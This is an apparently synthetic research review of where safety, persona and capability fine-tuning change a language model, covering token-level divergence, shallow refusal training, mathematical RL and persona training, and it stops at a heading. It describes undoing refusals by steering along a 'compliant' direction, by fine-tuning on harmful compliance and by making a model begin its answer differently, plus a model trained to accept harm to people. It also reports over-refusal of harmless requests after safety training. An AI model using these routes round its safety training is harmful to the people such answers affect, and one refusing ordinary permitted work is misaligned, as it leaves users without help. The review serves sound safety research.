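# Where safety, persona and capability fine-tuning change a language model

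## Three kinds of fine-tuning and the places a change can be found

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline requests or keep to one manner. In post-training, developers train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. Much of it serves one of three purposes: to make a model refuse harmful requests, to give it a particular character, or to make it better at tasks such as mathematics. Anyone checking a fine-tuned model needs to know where to look, so it matters whether these three kinds of fine-tuning change the model in different places. It also matters to developers who want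 a behaviour to outlast later training.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program running the model picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the model's behavior is described by the probabilities P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so at this level a refusal, a sarcastic tone and a correct sum are all patterns in these probabilities.

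A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers and keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position, according to Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that if a question comes after the passage it concerns, whatever the model has worked out about the passage must travel through the later positions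 to affect the answer.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training changes them, and afterwards they stay the same while the internal states vary with each prompt. Researchers can record, overwrite or add to these states. To find a direction along which a property such as harmfulness varies, they often average the states over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the residual stream while the model writes ("steering") tests whether it affects behaviour. A probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the property from the states, is a weaker test because the states may contain information that doesn't affect the model's answers.

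### The usual order of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, by minimising −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. Every response token contributes to this sum, including tokens that have little to do with what the developers want the model to learn.

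Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. A program checks them, for instance by matching a number or running code against its tests, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The standard RLVR objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, so a larger β penalises divergence more strongly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) drops this penalty and reports no instability.

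Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, where they applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, to the Llama 3.1 base models. They also released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from each stage, so researchers can see changes between stages that they would miss by comparing only the base and final models. In the 8B version, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 76.2 after SFT to 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR, while the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5.

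Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data and pretraining checkpoints. This allowed Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, to place the weakening of evil and sycophantic traits mostly at the DPO stage. But each stage starts from the model produced by the one before, so researchers can only measure the effect of DPO on a model that has already been through SFT. RLVR can be studied without SFT and DPO before it, because Ettinger and colleagues also released "RL-Zero" models, in which RLVR starts directly from the base model. They made these models to study how pretraining data affect reinforcement learning.

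### Safety, persona and capability

Safety fine-tuning is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They then posed harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, both plainly and in disguise. The base model gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 34.3%. Fine-tuning also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous from 6.0% to 59.6%.

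Persona fine-tuning gives a model a consistent character, manner or set of values, wanted or unwanted. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that "persona" has no settled definition in this literature, and treat it as a behavioural disposition that a judge can score against a written description. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used the same Llama model in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malevolent one. A larger model played each character to supply the preferred answers for DPO. They then used SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked with a copy of itself. Scores on common capability benchmarks barely changed.

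Capability fine-tuning is post-training meant to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics, coding or work in a professional domain. For example, the last stage of Tülu 3 8B's training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check compliance.

All three examples derive from one pretrained model, but each started from a different version of it. Nguyen and colleagues started with the base model, Maiya and colleagues with Meta's instruction-tuned release, which can already chat and refuse requests, and Lambert and colleagues with their own DPO checkpoint. Anyone comparing the sizes of the three changes would have to account for these different starting points.

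The boundaries between the three kinds are also less firm than the definitions suggest. For example, it is unclear whether refusal is part of a model's character. When Maiya and colleagues asked their models where to buy steroids, the original model refused in one flat sentence, the sarcastic one teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the protective one recommended a doctor, but all of them declined. The character changed how the model refused but not whether it refused, which suggests that character and refusal are separate. Zhong and Li found that in Llama 3.1 8B the direction for a compliant character and the direction for refusal are nearly at right angles (a cosine of −0.18, where −1 would mean exact opposites). Yet adding the compliant direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and removing it again at layer 20 brought them back to 96.8%.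 So the directions differ, but whether the model refuses still depends on the character. This result should be discounted somewhat, because more than half of the steered answers were degenerate rather than helpful, and because the prompts that defined "compliant" included requests for facts without warnings or caveats, which is already close to asking the model not to refuse.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, refusing would be one of the things the Assistant does, and the border between safety and persona fine-tuning nearly disappears. It seems safest to sort training by its purpose rather than by the behaviour involved, so training meant to produce refusals is safety fine-tuning, whatever it turns out to change.

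Instruction following is also hard to classify, but for a different reason. Lambert and colleagues list it among their core skills, next to mathematics, and train it with RLVR through demands such as an exact number of paragraphs. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark both papers use, as a "non-reasoning" task. Its results give that some support, since a model trained on worked mathematics solutions improved at mathematics but fell from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval. Meeting a precise, checkable demand can reasonably be called a capability. The general habit of answering a question, where a base model might continue with more questions, belongs to none of the three kinds and comes with becoming an assistant.

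### "Where" and "thin"

A change can be located by output position, in the weights, or in the internal states. To locate it by output position, we find the tokens of a text where the original and fine-tuned models' predictions differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position t it is Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)], summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where P is the fine-tuned model's distribution and Q is the original's. It is zero where the two agree. For the weights, subtracting the original values from the fine-tuned ones shows which layers and components changed. For the internal states, we run the same text through both models and compare their residual streams at each layer and position.

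Changes in a model's weights, internal states and outputs can differ in size and location. Each layer adds to a running total, so changing only layer 5's weights will usually alter the states at every later layer. Huan and colleagues note that large weight updates may leave outputs unchanged, while subtle ones can shift the internal states considerably. Laubrock found that post-training made models worse at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. In two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, however, the states that carried the effect were at the positions after the text, not at those of the text itself.

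"Thin" is looser still, and researchers use it and its relatives ("shallow", "superficial") for at least four properties.

- **Few tokens.** The fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original's at a handful of tokens. *Few tokens* may mean few positions or few vocabulary items: *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks the vocabulary by how far an aligned model's probabilities depart from its base model's on harmful questions, and keeps the top 50 as "safety tokens".
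- **Little information.** A short description, a few examples or a small file is enough to specify the behaviour. The superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mostly teaches format and style, belongs here.
- **A confined internal change.** The difference sits in a few layers, components or directions.
- **Easily lost.** A little further training, or a small intervention, removes the behaviour.

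A behaviour can require only a small change in a model's outputs but a lot of information to describe, or the reverse. Suppose a company has a million product codes, picks 10,000 of them at random, and fine-tunes a model to refuse any question about those codes. Only the first token of the answer has to change, from "The" to "Sorry", because even the original model would complete an apology once it had begun. But specifying which 10,000 codes were picked takes about 81,000 bits, roughly ten kilobytes, and a random list has no shorter description. If the company instead trains the model to write only in capital letters, nearly every token changes, but one short sentence describes the whole behaviour.

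Neither fact shows where in the network the list of codes is stored, or how long it would last. Training on a few hundred new examples might make "The" more likely than "Sorry" again for every code while the list stayed in the weights, where later training could use it to restore the refusal. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports something similar in two models, with three and seven billion weights. After further fine-tuning, a probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98 in both, but the score of the probe for whether the model would refuse or comply fell sharply.

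### Kind of training or method of training?

The three kinds are hard to compare mainly because developers train them with different methods. They often train capabilities with RLVR, because a program can check the answers to mathematics and coding problems, and they train refusal and character with SFT or DPO. The training data for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, follow this pattern. The table totals the prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list for each stage, using the 7B model's figures for SFT.

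| Prompts on | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 89,642 | 11,881 | none |
| The model's own identity | 290 | none | none |
| Mathematics | 857,566 | 19,370 | 30,186 |
| All subjects | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |

If a refusal learned during SFT and a mathematical skill learned during RL turned out to sit in different places in the model, either the behaviour or the training method could be the cause. A training stage can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. The reinforcement learning data included no safety dataset, but the 32B model's safety score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 during that stage, and to 83.6 when the team ran it longer.

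How much mathematics training changes a model's tokens depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions, either with SFT on a stronger model's solutions or with reinforcement learning on the final answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for one SFT version and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. In a single worked example, 390 tokens changed rank under SFT and 15 under reinforcement learning. Those are raw counts, and a longer answer has more tokens that can change, so the ratio probably overstates the difference between the methods.

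DPO and SFT can differ just as sharply in their effects. When Ettinger and colleagues used SFT to train a 7B model further on a stronger model's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to a much weaker model's, the score rose to 72.9.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using plain SFT, SFT on examples that reason about the request first, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in layers 22 to 27 under plain SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak under reasoning-based SFT. The component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head under plain SFT and an MLP under reasoning-based SFT. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but ORPO needs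 pairs of answers, which left it with 11,179 prompts rather than 20,000, and the reasoning examples contain text that the others lack. Some of the differences may therefore come from the data rather than the training method.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, raise this objection for mathematics. In the usual comparison, SFT trains on one correct solution per question, while reinforcement learning uses eight attempts. When they gave SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, its gains carried over to other kinds of reasoning as well as reinforcement learning's did, and with a well-chosen mixture of sources they carried over better. The best mixture drew 90% of its solutions from the model that reinforcement learning had produced, so this SFT result partly depended on reinforcement learning. Length of training also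 matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from mathematical SFT with a short run but got a different outcome with a longer one.

A fair test of whether fine-tuning for refusal, character and mathematics inherently differs would use the same starting checkpoint, method, amount of data and length of training for all three. The controlled studies above each cover only one kind of fine-tuning. Nguyen et al. studied refusal, while Huan et al. and Hou et al. studied mathematics.

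## Which output tokens change

Changes in a model's output are the easiest kind to measure, because the comparison needs only the original model, the fine-tuned model and a text. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the text shows whether fine-tuning changed a few predictions or many, and whether the changes are at the start of an answer or throughout it.

### Divergence at one position

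Suppose that a vocabulary holds only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and that fine-tuning raises the probability of opening an answer with "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.9. Taking P as the fine-tuned model's distribution and Q as the original's, the KL divergence at that position is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. KL has no upper limit. If the probability had moved from 0.001 to 0.999, KL would have been 6.9 nats, and it becomes infinite if the fine-tuned model assigns any probability to a token to which the original assigned zero.

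The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

In the example, M gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the JS divergence is about 0.37. JS divergence is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average.

With either measure, an average can hide a large change at one token. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the other 99 predictions don't change, the average KL is under 0.02, even though the model has gone from usually complying to usually refusing. An average also doesn't show how many tokens changed. The average of 0.084 that Huan and colleagues found after reinforcement learning could come from one token in 21 changing as much as "Sorry" does here, or from a slight change at every token. Most of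 the studies below therefore plot divergence by position or count the positions where it is large.

The measured divergence depends on the text as much as on the formula. Measuring it on the fine-tuned model's own answers shows where the original model would have written something else. The later positions of a harmful answer that the fine-tuned model would never have begun show whether the two models' predictions still differ that far into the answer.

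### The opening of an answer

Early measurements compared base models with the assistants fine-tuned from them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat respond to 1,000 varied instructions, always choosing its most probable token. They then checked how the base model, Llama-2-7B, ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of them first and another 14.5% second or third. They called the remaining 7.8% "shifted". Shifted tokens also made up less than a tenth of the total for two assistants trained by SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct.

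Most of the shifted tokens were related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". The words that carried the facts mostly did not change. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the key word, "Chihuahua", and the figures for the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

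The percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's earlier tokens, including openings such as "Thank you for asking! The", which it might not have written by itself. Even so, the base model's first choice differed at 22.3% of tokens, or about 45 places in a 200-token answer.

Lin and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the base and chat models fell as an answer went on. Towards the end, the base model assigned probabilities close to 1 to the chat model's tokens. Most of the instructions were ordinary requests with nothing to refuse.

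In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the same observation to explain refusal. They use "shallow safety alignment" to mean safety training that changes a model's predictions mainly over its first few output tokens. They measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both pairs the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later, and some way into a harmful answer the chat models predicted much the same continuation as the base models.

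The chat models also almost always opened their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues therefore gave openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training, let them continue, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the results were harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
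|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore brought both base models to about the same rates. This is partly to be expected, since instructions rarely follow an apology in ordinary text.

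Qi and colleagues supplied the opening whatever the request was, and a model treated this way would presumably refuse to give a cake recipe too. The experiment therefore does not show that a base model needs only five words to become safe. Safety training adds the ability to choose an opening that suits the request.

If a model's refusal depends on its opening words, the model may give a harmful answer when something makes it begin differently.

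### Scattered tokens in mathematical reasoning

Models trained to solve mathematics problems can help test whether early concentration is specific to refusals. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe that keeps the model fairly close to its starting point. The other was trained with DAPO, which drops the penalty for moving away from the base model and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. The comparison used the trained models' own solutions to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with 32 solutions to each.

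The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. This measure covers only the tokens that the models could produce under their sampling settings, so it leaves out small changes among very unlikely tokens. Estimates over the full vocabulary showed the same pattern.

On average, divergence was highest near the beginning of a solution, fell through the middle, and rose a little towards the end. The Qwen Pilot Team connects the early peak with the choice of approach and the late rise with formatting the answer and stopping. Individual solutions were much less regular, with isolated spikes anywhere in the text. Many of the tokens at those spikes were common function words or words related to reasoning, while numerals and operators rarely changed. But the word alone did not reliably predict divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens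 at high-divergence positions, yet the two models nearly agreed at the great majority of its occurrences.

The training algorithm's settings affect how widely the changes spread. The DAPO algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a set proportion within an update. The Qwen Pilot Team trained a 7B mathematics model on the same data with limits of 20% and 28%. The tighter limit changed fewer positions, but it changed the most affected ones more and produced a higher average divergence at the start of the answer. The number of changed positions therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to whether the training concerns mathematics or safety.

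Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) spread its changes even more widely. By the same measure, an SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B had high divergence at many more positions. The divergence stayed raised across the whole solution and was again highest near the start.

The team then tested whether this small number of changed predictions accounted for the gain in accuracy. The base model wrote a solution token by token, but wherever the JS divergence between the two models' predictions exceeded a threshold, the RL-trained model chose the next token before the base model continued. The team also ran the reverse experiment, with the base model choosing tokens for the RL-trained one. The table gives the average number of tokens that differed as a result, their share of the solution, and the accuracy before and after.

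| Test and training recipe | RL-trained model's tokens in base model's solutions | Base model's tokens in RL-trained model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 tokens (3.9%): 8.2% to over 25% | 29 tokens (5.0%): 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 tokens (7.8%): 8.2% to over 44% | 173 tokens (10.1%): 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 tokens (1.5%): 5.3% to over 14% | 31 tokens (4.7%): 12.7% to under 4% |
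| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 tokens (6.5%): 5.0% to over 33% | 181 tokens (9.9%): 32.0% to under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, changing about 4% of the tokens recovered the full gain from training. On AIME 2025, the mixture did slightly better than the RL-trained model alone. The tokens substituted by the base model mostly looked reasonable, and many might have seemed interchangeable with the originals, but the solutions still went wrong.

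RL training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the RL-trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

The procedure has to run the RL-trained model at every position to find where the two models disagree and what to write there. Someone with only the base model could not pick out those positions. The experiment therefore shows where in the output the models disagree and that these positions matter, but it does not show that the mathematical skill amounts to 38 tokens.

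The mathematics results also differ from those for refusal. Qi and colleagues obtained most of the effect of safety training by fixing a few consecutive words at the start of the response. In the mathematics experiments, the first few replacements already helped, but accuracy kept rising gradually as more were allowed.

Models that write long chains of reasoning depart further from the pattern of early changes. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model's solutions. They counted how often a much smaller model, an ordinary 1.5B instruction-tuned one, would have chosen a different token. The share of mismatches fell steeply at first to about 0.2, then rose to around 0.3 and stayed there. When they compared the instruction-tuned model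 with its base model, the share fell and stayed low.

The mismatches clustered at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the mismatch rate dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. A long solution has many sentences, and at the start of each one the model can question its last step or try another route.

The mismatch that Li and colleagues found between a 32B model and 1.5B models probably comes from training rather than size. They also tested a 1.5B model trained on similar reasoning data, and it agreed with the 32B model from the beginning and continued to do so. If size alone caused the mismatch, those two models would have disagreed as well.

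High divergence at the start of an answer therefore also occurs outside safety, both on ordinary instructions and in mathematics after either reinforcement learning or SFT. Refusals are unusual in how much the opening determines the rest of the answer. After "I apologize, but I cannot", little is left to decide, whereas a solution to a competition problem can go wrong at dozens of later points.

### Why the first tokens change most

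Qi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since it would be odd to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. SFT data therefore seldom includes refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful continuations, so there are few for training to penalise. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, the divergence at later positions rose.

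Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look instead at how much each token contributes to learning. The idea is easiest to see in SFT. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct next token has probability p, the derivative of its loss, −log p, with respect to its own logit is p − 1. Tokens the model already expects therefore contribute very little to learning. Training pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

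A refusal usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on. The base model may assign a low probability to "I cannot" after a harmful request, but once those words are in place it can predict much of what follows. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. They also assume that the logits change at a rate of at most C as the weights change. The gradient of the model's predictions at those later positions is therefore smaller than C√(2ε), which shrinks towards zero as the text becomes more predictable.

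From this they derive a theorem that both SFT and DPO mainly change predictions at early positions and leave later ones close to the base model's. Training might gradually destroy the predictability on which the argument depends, so they bound how much each step can reduce it and add up these bounds over a fixed number of steps. The result holds only if the steps are small enough, and the permitted size shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the theorem does not cover arbitrarily long training.

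The main assumption is also too strong for real text, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as the account requires, but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended writing, where many wordings would do equally well, and present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the claim.

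The softer version predicts much less concentration. A late token with an average probability of 0.5 pushes its own logit with an average strength of 0.5, while an early token's strength cannot exceed 1, and there are many more late tokens than early ones. The effect is probably also increased because nearly all refusals open alike, so their first tokens push the model in the same direction across examples, while the later tokens vary with the request and their effects may partly cancel out. If so, the later tokens still teach the model something, mainly about wording, which would fit the wide spread of changes that the Qwen Pilot Team found after SFT.

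When Qi and colleagues undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests, they found that both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Changes can also be concentrated in the first few tokens without any training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave one copy of the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B an added safety instruction and gave another copy no such instruction. They compared the two copies' predictions at each token of 500 responses that the copy without the instruction had written to harmful requests. The KL divergence rose sharply within the first 10 tokens and faded after about position 30. Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", had a higher divergence than their position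 alone would explain.

Both copies had identical weights, so gradients cannot explain the shape of that curve. It seems to come from how language models use context. The instruction strongly influences the first tokens of an answer, but a few lines into a compliant response, the response itself is strong evidence of what comes next, and both copies continue it. The training data, the gradients and this effect of context could each help explain why changes concentrate in early tokens, and current experiments do not separate them well. The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried fits all three explanations, because a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer is new to the training data and unlikely under the base model.

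### Safety training that changes later tokens

Safety training can change more than the first few words of a response. Fu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching Qwen3-0.6B to behave without a safety instruction as it did with one. The first was SFT on safe responses that the model had written when told to refuse. In the second, which they call OPSA, the model writes a response without the instruction, and training moves its predictions at each token towards those of a copy that has the instruction.

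Before SFT, the model's predictions differed from the instructed copy's mainly in the first 30 tokens. After SFT, they still differed there, and also across the rest of the response, which suggests that SFT altered later predictions that needed little correction. OPSA brought the predictions closer to the copy's, especially in the opening, where the model mostly decides whether to comply or refuse. Similarly, in mathematics, SFT changed more positions than training on the model's own answers did.

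In other cases, fine-tuning changes later tokens because the model makes its decision later in the output. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using a system prompt that tells the model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then reply. In one version, a simple rule checked whether the written decision matched the known nature of the conversation.

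When Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model under the same prompt, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision, and then faded as the reply went on. When they compared it with the original model without that prompt, the divergence was high from the first token and remained so. The second comparison includes the effect of asking for a different kind of answer, so it is a poor measure of what the training itself changed.

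The location of the peak was also consistent with the model's behaviour. Removing the written decision from the format reduced safety more than any other change Ma and colleagues tried, even though the assessment, the reward and the data stayed the same. Forcing the decision to be "REFUSE" produced a safe reply every time, even in the untrained model. A few tokens still determined most of what followed, but they now came after a passage of deliberation rather than at the start.

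In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with separate rewards for identifying the risk in a request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent, and giving useful advice within safe limits. The KL divergence from the model before training stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but low on general prompts. Safety training can evidently change late tokens without changing everything the model writes.

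A high divergence late in a response does not by itself make a refusal more robust. Training that only taught a model to end each refusal with a paragraph of advice would also produce late divergence, and one of the rewards used by Sun and colleagues favours constructive advice. Their behavioural tests help a little. In the 7B model, the rate of safe responses to the plain harmful requests of StrongREJECT rose from 52.1% to 99.0%, compared with 92.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward, so the final answers do not differ very much. The reasoning differed more. On a benchmark that tests whether the reasoning itself handles the risk properly, the model scored 77.9%, against 27.3% with the single reward and 24.6% before training. Since the reasoning makes up much of the text, a model that reasons differently about harmful requests should diverge over a long stretch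 of it.

### Personas

No published study appears to measure how much a persona-trained model diverges from the model it started from at each token position, though two come close.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 first-person scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. In a test where the model manages an operation and must choose between its objective and someone's welfare, the first copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the second in 56.3%, and the original model in 50.6%. Both copies then answered science questions unrelated to such choices.

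In these answers, the two copies disagreed about the most probable next token at only about 2% of positions. The words involved seemed harmless, such as "spread", "how" and "rather" in the harm-accepting copy's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the other's. As in the mathematics study, where a word occurred mattered more than which word it was. The copies disagreed at 35% of the places where "how" appeared in the harm-accepting copy's answers, and at none of those in the other's.

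Training on these few tokens still passed on some of the disposition. Tang and Yen trained smaller models on the answers, and these took on part of the difference between the two copies. In Granite-4.1-8B, the gap in harm avoidance was 23.5 percentage points. Leaving the positions where the two copies had different first choices out of the training loss cut the gap to 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of other positions did not reduce it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell only from 27.7 to 19.6 points, so most of the effect in that model came through tokens on which the copies agreed.

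The 2% figure is not comparable with the figures for refusal or mathematics. Tang and Yen compared two trained models with each other, not with the model both were trained from, and used questions where neither disposition was likely to show. The share would surely be higher on a question about weighing profit against safety.

The other study, *Persistent Personas?* (2025), followed characters that were assigned by a prompt rather than trained. Some of the dialogues ran for more than 100 rounds. As a dialogue went on, wording typical of the character became less common and wording typical of the plain model became more common. One explanation the paper considers is that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the character description at the top. A trained character does not depend on such a description, so it may not fade in the same way.

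The result of a proper measurement is hard to guess, partly because a persona can be obvious in every line and still produce little token-level divergence. In the earlier example, training a model to write only in capitals changed nearly every token. But once the first sentence of an answer is in capitals, the original model will probably predict more capitals too, so its divergence from the fine-tuned model could be small over the rest of the answer. On a normally written answer, the two models' predictions would differ at almost every word.

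A sarcastic or affectionate character might fall in between, with the fine-tuned model's predictions differing from the starting model's again at the start of each sentence, as they do for the reasoning model's "wait" and "perhaps". To test this, researchers would need to run both models over answers written by each. If fine-tuning only sets the tone at the start, the difference on the character model's own answers should peak early and then fade. New peaks should keep appearing if fine-tuning is also needed to sustain the character, no matter how much of the answer is already in character.

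## How much information a behaviour needs

The examples of capital letters and product codes showed that the number of tokens fine-tuning changes is a poor guide to how much the model had to learn. Several groups have therefore tried to measure the information itself by counting training examples, trained weights or bits.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining. Alignment, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

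The hypothesis claims that post-training adds no knowledge, adds no capabilities, mostly sets the style, and needs only a few examples. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a model might learn nothing new and still need 100,000 examples before it reliably used the knowledge and capabilities it already had.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants, and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. In a separate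 test on a model with 7 billion weights, using 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

This evidence best supports the claim about style. The judges chose the answer they preferred, so a fluent wrong answer could win. The evidence includes little about refusal, because only 13 training examples involved a harmful or toxic request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, Zhou and colleagues found 80% of the answers safe, but only six out of ten when the user had malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model suggested an antihistamine.

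### Style levels off before reasoning does

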